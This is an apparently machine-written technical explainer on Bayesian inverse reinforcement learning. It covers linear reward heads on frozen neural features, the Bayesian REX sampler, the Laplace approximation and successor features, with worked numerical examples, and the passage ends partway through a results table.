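# Linear reward heads on frozen neural features for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

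## What is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and why is it slow?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its actions. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number according to how desirable it is. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a probability distribution over reward functions, which shows how uncertain the reward function remains given the evidence. Computing that distribution is slow, and often too slow to attempt when the inputs are images. One way to avoid this problem is to use a linear reward head on frozen neural features. A pretrained neural network turns each situation into a list of numbers, and its weights stay fixed, so inference only has to determine how much each number counts towards the reward.

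### Decision problems

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of acting step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state from a given state and action. ("Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.) A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted.

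Ordinary reinforcement learning takes R as given and looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Its central quantity is the optimal action value Q*(s,a), which is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Computing Q* is slow because the value of one action depends on the best choices in the states that may follow.

Suppose a person is standing in a hall. Turning left leads to the lounge, where the person stays forever and collects a reward of 1 per step. Turning right leads to a passage, from which the person can return to the hall or go on to the library and stay there forever, collecting x per step. The hall and the passage give no reward, and γ is 0.9. Staying in the lounge forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and it begins one step after the hall, so Q*(hall, left) = 9. If x = 2, the best plan after turning right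 is to go on to the library, and Q*(hall, right) = 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. If x = 1, the same plan is still best and is worth 8.1. But if x = 0, the library gives no reward, so the best plan after turning right is to go back through the hall to the lounge, and Q*(hall, right) = 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. Changing one reward can therefore change the best plan, which Q* depends on.

### Why one best guess is not enough

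Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function R from an expert's behaviour. The observer knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, and has a record of what the expert did. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. Some of these functions are absurd. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward explains any behaviour (Jordan Alexander, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018). To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used heuristics that favour the reward function that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from other policies.

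A tie-break of that kind selects one of the remaining candidates by a heuristic rather than by evidence from the expert's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which the expert keeps returning to one state, where the best action leads at random to any of three states. A high reward in any one of those three would explain the behaviour, so they conclude that only a probability distribution can represent what the observer knows. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of this uncertainty. Several reward functions may explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and in practice the demonstrations are few.

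### Ramachandran and Amir's method

Ramachandran and Amir treat each of the expert's choices as evidence. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise return (and is not, say, exploring) and keeps to one policy throughout. The higher an action's Q*, the likelier the expert is to choose it:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

This is the Boltzmann likelihood. The sum is over all actions b available in state s. The inverse temperature β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, represents the expert's reliability. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the reward, while a large β describes an expert who almost never errs. An occasional mistake therefore lowers the likelihood of the true reward function without ruling it out. Ramachandran and Amir leave the denominator as an unspecified normalising constant. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) write it out as above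 in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. The full form matters because the denominator also changes with the reward.

The likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations D is the product of these terms over the recorded choices. Bayes' rule combines it with a prior P(R), the observer's beliefs before seeing any data, to give the posterior:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

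Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior where most states should have a reward near zero, and a beta prior for problems with a few valuable goal states among many poor ones.

In the building example, the observer initially thinks x = 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, sets β = 0.5, and then sees the person turn right.

| Reward x in the library | Q*(hall, left) | Q*(hall, right) | Chance of turning right | Posterior after the right turn |
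|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7.29 | 0.30 | 18% |
| 1 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.39 | 23% |
| 2 | 9 | 16.2 | 0.97 | 59% |

If the person then walks on from the passage into the library, the posterior becomes under 1% for x = 0, 22% for x = 1 and 77% for x = 2. Two steps have nearly ruled out x = 0, but x = 1 is still plausible. A method that returned only its best guess would report x = 2 without showing this uncertainty.

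Three candidates fit into a table. A real reward function has a number for every state, and the constant that would make the posterior add up to one is an integral over all such functions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets by without the constant. It is a random walk through the space of reward functions which, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and each step needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, from which the constant cancels. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors:

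1. Start from a random reward vector R and solve its decision problem, which gives an optimal policy π.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward vector R′ on the grid.
3. Compute the value of every action in every state under R′, for an agent that afterwards follows π.
4. If some action now beats the one that π prescribes, solve the decision problem afresh for R′.
5. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations from the resulting Q*, and multiply it by the prior.
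6. Move to R′ if its posterior density is at least as high as that of R. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and otherwise stay at R. Return to step 2.

A learner that only wants to do well on average needs only the mean of the samples. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean minimises the expected loss. They prefer the mean to the single most probable reward function because the posterior typically has several peaks. The spread of the samples matters when the learner wants protection against bad cases or has to decide which demonstration to request next.

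### Where the time goes

Steps 3 and 4 make the algorithm slow. Ramachandran and Amir call the calculation of Q* "an expensive operation", and they designed PolicyWalk to reduce the work. Step 3 is linear algebra, and when step 4 requires a new policy, the search starts from the old one, which usually needs only small changes. Even so, every proposed reward requires at least a check, over all states and actions, that the old policy is still optimal. Their experiments used random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states.

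They also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only about as fast as N², where N is the number of states. But the theorem requires rewards no larger than the order of 1/N. With β fixed and about N observations, rewards that small can change the log-likelihood only by a bounded amount, so the guarantee covers only posteriors that stay within a constant factor of the flat prior. Sharper posteriors may take much longer.

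A video game has no table of states to check, so the program has to learn Q* by playing. Brown and colleagues say that one such training run takes several hours or even days. At an hour per proposal, 10,000 proposals would take about fourteen months. Using fewer is difficult. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the inference may need thousands of planning runs. They add that a simple random walk rejects most proposals if its jumps are long and produces nearly identical successive samples if they are short. Their solution, which the 2026 paper extends to two Atari games, is to do the inference over Q-values and compute the rewards from those. According to Brown and colleagues, the amount of computation required had limited Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to low-dimensional problems, often with a handful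 of hand-made features.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations are not the only evidence about a reward function. A person can also look at two trajectories and say which is better. The standard model for such judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, which Brown and colleagues use in this form:

P(τ_j preferred to τ_i) = exp(βR(τ_j)) / (exp(βR(τ_i)) + exp(βR(τ_j)))

Here R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along trajectory τ, and β is now the reliability of the person's judgements. Dividing through by the numerator turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(τ_j) − R(τ_i)))), a logistic function of the difference between the two returns.

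Take two clips from the building. In one the person goes from the hall to the lounge and stays for three steps, a return of 3. In the other the person goes through the passage and spends two steps in the library, a return of 2x. With β = 1 and x = 2 the returns are 4 and 3, and the chance that a judge prefers the library clip is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. With x = 1 it is 0.27, and with x = 0 it is 0.05. If the judge does prefer the library clip, an observer who began with equal odds ends at about 5%, 26% and 70% for x = 0, 1 and 2. (Had β been 5, the 0.73 would have been 0.99; at β = 0 it would have been 0.5, and the observer would have learned nothing.)

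This calculation does not use Q*. Both clips are already recorded, and each clip's return is the sum of the rewards over its states, so the observer never has to work out what the person would have done next. Brown and colleagues built their method on this property, since computing the likelihood requires neither a planner nor further interaction with the environment. Comparisons require a ranking, which demonstrations lack, though Brown and colleagues mention that it can be obtained without human labels, for instance by watching a learner improve. The model also assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward inside it, so the formula does not fit a judge who considers what would happen after the clip ends.

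Even without the planner, the random walk is a problem if the reward function is a deep neural network. The walk has to explore the space of all the network's weights, and MCMC works poorly in spaces that large. The reward needs to be described with fewer parameters, and the field has had a way to do this since its beginnings.

### From hand-made features to the last layer of a network

When the state space is too large for a separate reward in every state, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features, α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), where each φ is a measurable property of the state and only the weights are unknown. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based their method on this form, r(s) = w·φ(s). They noticed that, because the weights are the same at every step, the expected return of a policy is w·Φ, where Φ is the expected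 (here discounted) sum of the features under the policy. These sums are the feature counts, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature counts have the same expected return for any w.

Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator uses 15 such features. Five describe the car's position (three lanes, and off the road on either side), and ten describe the distance to the nearest car in the lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of several styles, and the algorithm found weights to match. For a considerate style, the weight on collisions was −0.077 and the weight on the right-hand lane, which the driver preferred, was +0.032. For a style in which the driver hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. Abbeel and Ng note that these are not guaranteed to be the driver's true weights.

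As Abbeel and Ng remark, every reward function is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature. The difficulty is finding a short list of features that still captures what the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng could write down such a list for driving, but there is no obvious one for the pixels of a video game. They left the automatic construction of features as an open problem.

A neural network learns features during training. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. In a network that outputs a reward, the last layer commonly has a single output, a weighted sum of the k numbers it receives from the penultimate layer. If φ(s) denotes those k numbers and w denotes the last layer's weights, the network's output is w·φ(s). This is the formula of Abbeel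 and Ng, with features that are learned rather than written by hand. Bayesian REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, first trains such a network and then freezes every layer before the last. The frozen part is the backbone, and the last layer is the linear reward head. The random walk then explores only the head's k weights.

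## How does a linear reward head make posterior sampling cheap?

A linear head reduces the number of weights that the random walk has to explore. It also makes each step take much less computation, because the return of a trajectory depends on the recorded states only through k totals, which a program can compute in advance.

### Adding up the features once

The Bradley-Terry likelihood needs the return of each trajectory. With a linear head, w is the same at every state, so it can come outside the sum of the rewards:

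R(τ) = Σ_s w·φ(s) = w·Σ_s φ(s) = w·Φ_τ

Φ_τ, the trajectory's feature count, does not depend on w. A program can therefore run the backbone over every recorded state once, add up the features, and store only the k totals for each trajectory. Computing the return under any proposed w then takes k multiplications and a sum, regardless of the trajectory's length. The probability that a person prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is σ(βw·(Φ_j − Φ_i)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function.

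Storing each trajectory's feature totals works only if the backbone is frozen and the head is linear. If the backbone's weights could change, φ(s) would change with every proposal and the stored totals would be out of date. If the head were non-linear, the return could not be computed from the totals. Suppose the reward were max(0, w·φ(s)), and a trajectory had two states with w·φ(s) equal to 3 and −3. The rewards would be 3 and 0, so the return would be 3, but applying the same function to the total would give 0. The program would have to recompute the reward at each state for every new w.

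### Two separate savings

Bayesian REX is fast for two separate reasons. The first is that using rankings removes the need for planning. This would help with any form of reward function, even a deep network in which every weight can change.

With such a network, though, each proposal would still require a fresh pass over all the data. Brown and colleagues give the computation for N proposals as O(mTN|R|), which means that it grows in proportion to mTN|R|. Here m is the number of trajectories, T is the number of states in each, and |R| is the number of calculations in one pass through the reward network. The frozen linear form needs only one pass over the data, which reduces the computation to O(mT|R| + mkN). The first term is that pass, which computes the feature counts, and the second is the m dot products of length k for each proposal.

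| Evidence and reward function | Work for each proposal | Work done once, before sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, classical method | Solve a decision problem | None |
| Rankings, any network weight may change | mT passes through the network | None |
| Rankings, linear head on frozen features | mk multiplications | mT passes through the network |

Suppose a chain evaluates 100,000 proposals on 12 trajectories of 1,000 states each, using 64 features. Judging by its layer sizes, the network that Brown and colleagues use for Atari games needs very roughly five million multiplications per pass. Without stored feature counts, the chain would need 1.2 billion passes, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. With them, it needs 12,000 passes, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, plus only 77 million more to evaluate all 100,000 proposals. The whole chain therefore takes about as much computation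 as a single proposal would without stored counts.

An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Niekum (2019), *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, contains the same identity but counts one dot product per comparison instead of one per trajectory. Computing the returns first takes less computation if the trajectories are fully ranked, because 12 trajectories need only 12 dot products but form 66 pairs. The mkN term omits the logistic function, which the program evaluates for every pair. This omission hardly matters with 66 pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of m, and with 64 features it exceeds mk at about 130 trajectories.

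The measured times differ as much as the formulas suggest. With 66 preferences, Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 proposals in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor, or about 3 milliseconds per proposal. For the classical method, they estimate that a single sample takes more than ten hours of training a reinforcement learning agent on a dedicated graphics processor, which is over ten million times as long. The five minutes cover only the random walk, not the training of the backbone. Anyone who wants a policy must still train one on the inferred reward, but only once, after sampling, instead of for every proposal.

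Rankings are also a different kind of evidence from demonstrations, and a few of them can contain very little information. Brown and colleagues compared the classical method with Bayesian REX on 100 small random gridworlds, where planning is fast enough to run both. They gave the classical method optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX the same number of ranked random trajectories. With two demonstrations and two ranked trajectories, the classical method's policies fell short of the best possible return by 0.044 on average, and those of Bayesian REX by 1.779. This is unsurprising, since two ranked trajectories give only one comparison. With ten of each, the shortfalls were 0.020 and 0.019.

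### The random walk, step by step

After the backbone has been frozen and the feature counts stored, the algorithm of Brown and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Start from a random weight vector w of length 1.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to each weight, and divide the result by its length, so that the proposal w̃ also has length 1.
3. Compute the likelihood of all the comparisons under w̃ from the stored feature counts, with β = 1, and multiply it by the prior.
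4. Divide this by the same product for the current w. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and move to w̃ if the number is below the ratio.
5. Record the current weights, which means recording the old w again if the walk did not move. Return to step 2.

The sampler runs for 200,000 steps. It discards the first 5,000 as burn-in, since they may still depend on the starting point, and keeps every 20th weight vector after that, which leaves 9,750. For the game Seaquest, it uses a larger step size of 0.05.

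Fixing the length of w settles the scale of the rewards, which a ranking says little about. The prior treats all directions alike, except that it rules out any w that gives the lowest-ranked trajectory a negative return. (The formula printed in the appendix is evidently a mistake. It allows w only when an exponential is negative, which never happens, but the text around it states the rule clearly.)

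Step 4 uses the plain ratio of posterior densities, which is correct only if the sampler is as likely to propose a move from w to w̃ as the reverse. This holds on a sphere because the chance of proposing w̃ depends only on the angle between the two vectors. *Stereographic Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Yang, Łatuszyński and Roberts, 2022) uses the same symmetry for a sampler that takes a Gaussian step at a tangent to the sphere and projects back onto it. Brown and Niekum's earlier version scaled the weights so that their absolute values added up to 1. These vectors differ in Euclidean length, so the symmetry fails and the plain ratio is only approximately correct.

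As an example of one step of the walk, suppose there are two features and three trajectories, with feature counts Φ₁ = (1, 1), Φ₂ = (2, 3) and Φ₃ = (4, 2). A person ranks the first trajectory below the second and the second below the third. The walk is at w = (0.8, 0.6) and proposes w̃ = (0.6, 0.8). The prior allows both vectors because they have length 1 and give the first trajectory a positive return.

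| Weights | Returns of trajectories 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of preferring 2 to 1 | Chance of preferring 3 to 1 | Chance of preferring 3 to 2 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4, 3.4, 4.4 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4, 3.6, 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The likelihood at each point is the product of the three probabilities. It is 0.61 at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.50 at the proposed point, so the walk moves there with probability 0.50/0.61, or 0.82. The walk would always make the reverse move, because the ratio would then be above 1. Over a long run, it therefore spends more time near (0.8, 0.6) than near the other point, in the proportion 0.61 to 0.50.

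The three comparisons leave w quite uncertain. The likelihood peaks at 0.66, at about w = (0.95, 0.32), and is still 0.17 at w = (0, 1), which puts the second trajectory above the third. The product also treats the comparisons as three separate judgements, although someone who puts 1 below 2 and 2 below 3 has already implied that 1 is below 3. With 12 ranked trajectories, the same method multiplies 66 factors, even though 11 comparisons between neighbours would determine the ranking. If the person made one ranking rather than 66 judgements, the posterior is probably narrower than it should be.

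### Proposals are not independent samples

The 100,000 vectors generated in five minutes are steps of a walk, and each is close to the one before, so an average over them is less precise than an average over 100,000 independent draws from the posterior. How much less precise depends on the autocorrelation time, the number of steps after which the walk's position depends little on where it was. Brown and colleagues do not give a figure for this, but one can calculate it in a simple case.

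Suppose that the posterior is flat, so that every direction of w is equally probable and the walk accepts every proposal. Step 2 adds noise of size σ (now the step size, not the logistic function) in each of k directions. One of these directions runs along w itself, and dividing by the length cancels nearly all of that movement. The other k − 1 are at right angles to w, and their squared lengths add up to about (k − 1)σ². Before the division, then, the vector has a length of about √(1 + (k − 1)σ²). Dividing by this length shrinks the part that points along the old w from 1 to about

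ρ = 1 − (k − 1)σ²/2

The sideways movements average to zero, so the expected new vector is ρ times the old one, and after n steps the correlation with the starting point is ρⁿ. This correlation falls to 1/e, or about 0.37, after roughly 2/((k − 1)σ²) steps. With k = 64 features and a step size of σ = 0.005, this is 2/(63 × 0.000025), or about 1,270 steps.

Keeping every 20th vector does little to reduce correlations that last this long, since neighbouring vectors in the thinned chain would still have a correlation of 0.98. For estimating an average weight, a chain is equivalent to a number of independent draws that is about its length divided by twice the autocorrelation time. The 195,000 steps after the burn-in would therefore be equivalent to about 77 independent draws, and an estimate of the 5th percentile would depend on about four of them. The burn-in would be long enough, at four autocorrelation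 times.

This calculation assumes a flat posterior, and the posteriors of the Atari chains were not flat. Where the comparisons confine w to a narrow region, the walk has less distance to cover but also rejects more of its proposals. The flat case is probably still realistic, though, because twelve trajectories have at most 11 independent differences between their feature counts. The likelihood can therefore vary along at most 11 of the 64 directions, and the data give the walk no information about the other 53 or more. Only the autocorrelation of the actual chains could show how quickly they mixed. Brown and colleagues' safety bounds assume, among other things, rapid mixing, meaning a short autocorrelation time.

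The 2019 paper offers some evidence of mixing. Brown and Niekum plotted three randomly chosen weights over a chain of 100,000 steps for the game Breakout and judged that they "appear to be rapidly mixing". But that chain scaled its 65 weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, which makes the average weight about 0.015 in size and a step of 0.005 a third of that. The later method scales its 64 weights to form a vector of length 1, so their typical size is 0.125 and the same step is only 4% of it. A random walk whose steps are eight times smaller relative to the weights needs about 65 times as many steps to cover the same relative distance, so the plots are weak evidence of how well the later method mixes.

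A larger step size or a longer chain would easily remedy this. The autocorrelation time falls with the square of the step size, so in the flat case the step of 0.05 used for Seaquest would reduce it from 1,270 to about 13. At 3 milliseconds per proposal, a chain of ten million proposals would take about eight hours, still less than the time Brown and colleagues give for one classical sample.

Other samplers can also avoid small steps. *Dimension-independent Markov chain Monte Carlo on the sphere* (Lie, Rudolf and colleagues, 2021) describes samplers that give the current direction a random length, make a move in ordinary space that would leave a Gaussian prior unchanged, and project the result back onto the sphere. In the paper's experiments, these samplers stayed efficient as the number of dimensions grew, while some other samplers for curved spaces became less efficient. The simplest prior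 the paper covers is uniform on the unit sphere, so the method would suit Bayesian REX. One of the samplers, based on elliptical slice sampling, needs no step size.

### Replacing the walk with a Gaussian

A linear head also allows sampling without a random walk, through the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its highest point. With the preference likelihood and a Gaussian prior, the posterior for a linear head has exactly one peak. The approximation is rough for a deep network because the posterior may have many peaks.

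To see why, write z for the difference in features between the preferred item and the other one in each comparison. Set β to 1, and let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for each weight. This prior replaces the unit-length constraint. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

ℓ(w) = Σ log σ(w·z) − (λ/2)‖w‖²

where σ is again the logistic function and the sum runs over the comparisons. Differentiating once gives the gradient, Σ (1 − σ(w·z))z − λw. Each comparison pulls w towards its own z, with a force equal to the probability that w still gives to the wrong answer, while the prior pulls w back towards zero. Differentiating again and changing the sign gives the Hessian of the negative log posterior, a k-by-k matrix that describes the curvature:

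H = Σ σ(w·z)(1 − σ(w·z)) zz′ + λI

Here zz′ is the outer product of z with itself, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is z_i z_j, and I is the identity matrix. zz′ never contributes negative curvature, its multiplier is positive, and λI adds positive curvature in every direction. The log posterior is therefore strictly concave, with a single peak ŵ that ordinary optimisation will find from any starting point.

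Near the peak the gradient is zero, so the log posterior is approximately ℓ(ŵ) − ½(w − ŵ)′H(w − ŵ). The exponential of this expression is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. And because the reward is linear in w, the Gaussian carries over to rewards without further approximation. An item with features z has an expected reward of ŵ·z and a standard deviation of

u(z) = √(z′H⁻¹z)

The formula also holds for the difference between two items' rewards if z is the difference between their features. Each comparison reduces the standard deviation along its own z, and the standard deviation stays at the prior's value in any direction that no comparison has tested.

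*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses. This head has about 512 parameters and sits on top of a frozen language model. The paper applies the approximation after training, without changing the training procedure or the architecture.

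In the three-trajectory example, the feature differences are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). With λ = 1, the peak is at ŵ = (0.81, 0.27), which points in the same direction as the best vector on the unit circle. The multipliers for the three comparisons are 0.16, 0.06 and 0.16, and the Hessian has 2.35 and 1.88 on its diagonal and 0.18 off it. For a new pair in which one item has one unit more of the first feature and one unit less of the second, the expected difference in reward is 0.54, with a standard deviation of 1.02. The standard deviation was 1.41 before any comparisons, but it is still too large to say with any confidence which item is better.

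### What happens when the multipliers are dropped

The multipliers σ(w·z)(1 − σ(w·z)) are the weights in the weighted sum of outer products. Each is at most 1/4, the value for a comparison that the model regards as a coin toss, and close to zero for one that it finds obvious. They depend on the current estimate ŵ. In active learning, where the program chooses new comparisons as it goes along, every update of ŵ therefore changes every term of the Hessian. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, follows earlier work by Das and colleagues and leaves the multipliers out:

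H₀ = Σ zz′ + λI

Each new comparison adds one outer product to this matrix, so a standard formula can update the inverse with about k² multiplications instead of the roughly k³ needed to invert the matrix from scratch.

Replacing a multiplier of at most 1/4 with 1 makes the posterior overconfident, because each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. Where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviation is half its proper value or less. In the example, H₀ has diagonal entries of 15 and 7 and off-diagonal entries of 3, and the standard deviation for the new pair falls from 1.02 to 0.54. The expected difference is also 0.54, so it moves from about half a standard deviation from zero to a full one with no new evidence.

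*RewardUQ* forms its upper and lower bounds by multiplying the standard deviation by an adjustable factor. This factor can correct an error that is the same in all directions, but not one that varies by direction. A comparison whose outcome the model predicts with 99% probability has a multiplier of about 0.01, so it should count for a twenty-fifth as much as a coin toss. Without the multipliers, the two count equally. H₀ also does not depend on ŵ, or on which item people preferred, since zz′ stays the same when z changes sign. The resulting uncertainty depends on which pairs people compared and not on their answers. This makes it easy to plan a set of queries in advance, but surprising answers cannot change the uncertainty estimate.

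The formulas printed in *RewardUQ* also scale λ inconsistently. The loss that determines ŵ is an average over the n comparisons, while the Hessian is a sum over them, so the same λ represents a prior n times stronger in the first formula than in the second. Anyone who implements the method has to multiply or divide by n in one place so that the centre and the width belong to the same posterior.

### Choosing between the two

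For a small head and a few dozen comparisons, both methods take minutes at most, so the choice should depend on accuracy. The random walk is more accurate here because a posterior based on little data is skewed. Once w agrees with the comparisons, lengthening it barely changes the likelihood, but reversing it lowers the likelihood sharply. In the three-trajectory example with the Gaussian prior, the true posterior mean, computed by numerical integration, is about (1.02, 0.34), while the Laplace approximation places the mean at the posterior's peak, (0.81, 0.27). The random walk can also handle hard constraints, such as unit length or the rule against negative returns, which a Gaussian cannot represent.

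More data favors the Gaussian approximation over the walk. For n comparisons and k weights, computing the likelihood takes about nk multiplications and computing the full Hessian takes about nk², so one Hessian takes about as long as k steps of the walk. *RewardUQ* trains on about 62,000 comparisons. With that many comparisons and a head of 512 weights, like that of Cercola and colleagues, 200,000 steps of the walk would take as long as about 390 Hessians, while finding the peak usually takes only a handful. More comparisons also tend to make the posterior more nearly Gaussian, at least in the directions they test, so the approximation becomes more accurate as the walk becomes slower.

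Draws from the Laplace Gaussian are independent, unlike successive draws from an MCMC chain. A quantity that is linear in w, such as a policy's expected return, needs no draws at all, because it is also Gaussian under this approximation and its 5th percentile is its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. The accuracy of that figure depends on the tail of the true posterior, where a Gaussian fitted at the peak is least reliable. Running an MCMC chain for longer reduces its error, but drawing more samples from the Gaussian does not correct its shape.

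## Does the saving carry over from rankings to plain demonstrations?

With a linear head alone, inference from demonstrations still takes a lot of computation. The Boltzmann likelihood of an action depends on Q*, which is defined by the best later choices. Those choices vary with the weights, so no single list of feature counts works for every proposed weight vector. Several newer methods avoid repeated planning, but they do so by other means that do not combine easily with a linear head.

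### Why the optimal value bends

For a fixed policy π the expected return is w·Φ_π, so evaluating the policy once gives its value under every w. The optimal value is the highest of these returns over all policies:

V*(w) = max_π w·Φ_π

Each policy's value is a linear function of w, and V* is the maximum of these functions. V* is linear wherever the same policy stays optimal, and its slope changes where a different policy becomes optimal.

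In the building example, let the first feature be 1 in the lounge and the second be 1 in the library, with both zero elsewhere. Starting from the hall with γ = 0.9, going to the lounge gives discounted feature counts of (9, 0), and going to the library gives (0, 8.1). If at least one weight is positive, V* = max(9w₁, 8.1w₂). This is 9 at w = (1, 0) and 8.1 at w = (0, 1), but halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), it is 4.5 rather than their average of 8.55. The optimal value between two weight vectors therefore cannot be calculated from the optimal values at those two vectors alone.

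The bend also removes the guarantee of a single posterior peak that comes with the preference likelihood. With the lounge weight fixed at 1 and the library weight called x, as before, Q*(hall, right) = max(7.29, 8.1x), because a person who has turned right can still go back to the lounge. This is constant for x below 0.9 and rises after that. Suppose the observer's prior for x is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, β is 0.5, and the person turns right. The posterior then has one peak at x = 0 and another, almost as high, at about x = 1.3, with a dip at 0.9 to two-thirds of the height. A Laplace approximation centred on the higher peak, at x = 0, would reproduce the prior.

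There are too many policies to list the feature counts of each one in advance. In a world of 36 squares with four possible moves from each, there are 4³⁶ policies that always make the same move from the same square, or about 5 × 10²¹. Most of them are never the best for any w, but finding the ones that are best for some w takes planning.

### Storing a few good policies

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store feature counts for a small set of policies instead. The successor features ψ^π(s,a) are the expected discounted feature counts of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. For any reward weights w, the value of that action is Q^π(s,a) = w·ψ^π(s,a). Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can learn successor features by treating each feature as a reward.

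When a new w comes along, each stored policy costs one dot product per action. No policy can do better than the optimal one, so the best stored value is a lower bound:

max_i w·ψ_i(s,a) ≤ Q*(s,a)

If the successor features are exact, an agent that always takes the action with the highest bound does at least as well as every stored policy. Barreto and colleagues tested this approach on 250 successive navigation tasks that differed only in their rewards. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies.

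Such an agent needs only a good policy, but computing a likelihood requires accurate values. Suppose the observer of the building has stored only the policy of heading for the lounge. The bound on Q*(hall, right) is then 7.29 whatever x is. For x = 2 the true value is 16.2, so the computed probability of turning right is 0.30 instead of 0.97, and observing a right turn reveals nothing about x. If the observer also stores the policy of heading for the library, the bound is exact for every x.

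Problems with more features can need far more stored policies for the same guarantee. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact successor features, their agent falls short of the optimum by at most 2φ_max·d/(1 − γ). Here φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector, and d is the distance from w to the nearest weight vector for which the program has stored an optimal policy. The same limit applies to the error of the lower bound. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.5, the limit is 10φ_max, which is half the distance between the lowest and highest returns possible with a unit-length w. Guaranteeing even this for every direction of w would take about a hundred stored policies with four features, as in the navigation tasks, but more than 10²⁰ with 64.

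The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because a posterior may occupy only a small part of the sphere. Still, Brown and Niekum considered transfer methods of this kind when designing the predecessor of Bayesian REX, and decided against them because loose bounds make accurate likelihood ratios difficult to compute.

### A different model of the expert

The maximum-entropy model replaces the likelihood of single actions with the likelihood of whole trajectories. It makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return. With a linear head, and if every move has a certain outcome, this gives

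P(τ | w) = exp(w·Φ_τ) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_τ′ exp(w·Φ_τ′)

The numerator needs only the stored feature counts of the demonstration. The logarithm of the whole expression is also concave in w, which removes the problem of several peaks. But Z(w) is a sum over every trajectory the expert could have followed, and with four moves and 20 steps there are about 10¹². In a small world, a program can compute the sum by working backwards from the last step, which is planning with a soft maximum instead of the ordinary one. In a large world, it has to estimate the sum from sampled trajectories, and a sample that suits one w may be poor for another.

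The Bradley-Terry model is the same formula with only two terms in the denominator, one for each clip the person compared. Rankings take so little computation because the program already has the feature counts for both clips. For a demonstration, the denominator needs a term for everything the expert might have done.

One could supply the missing alternatives by pairing each demonstration with a few random trajectories and assuming the expert would prefer the demonstration. Brown and colleagues tried this in the gridworlds where they compared Bayesian REX with the classical method.

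### How much rankings and demonstrations reveal

Each of the 100 worlds was a 6 by 6 grid with four binary features and a true reward linear in those features. Because γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, every return lies between −10 and 10. The table shows how far, on average, the policy that is optimal under the posterior mean reward falls short of the best possible return. Brown and colleagues ran some conditions twice, with slightly different results, and the table shows one run of each.

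| Method and evidence | 2 trajectories | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
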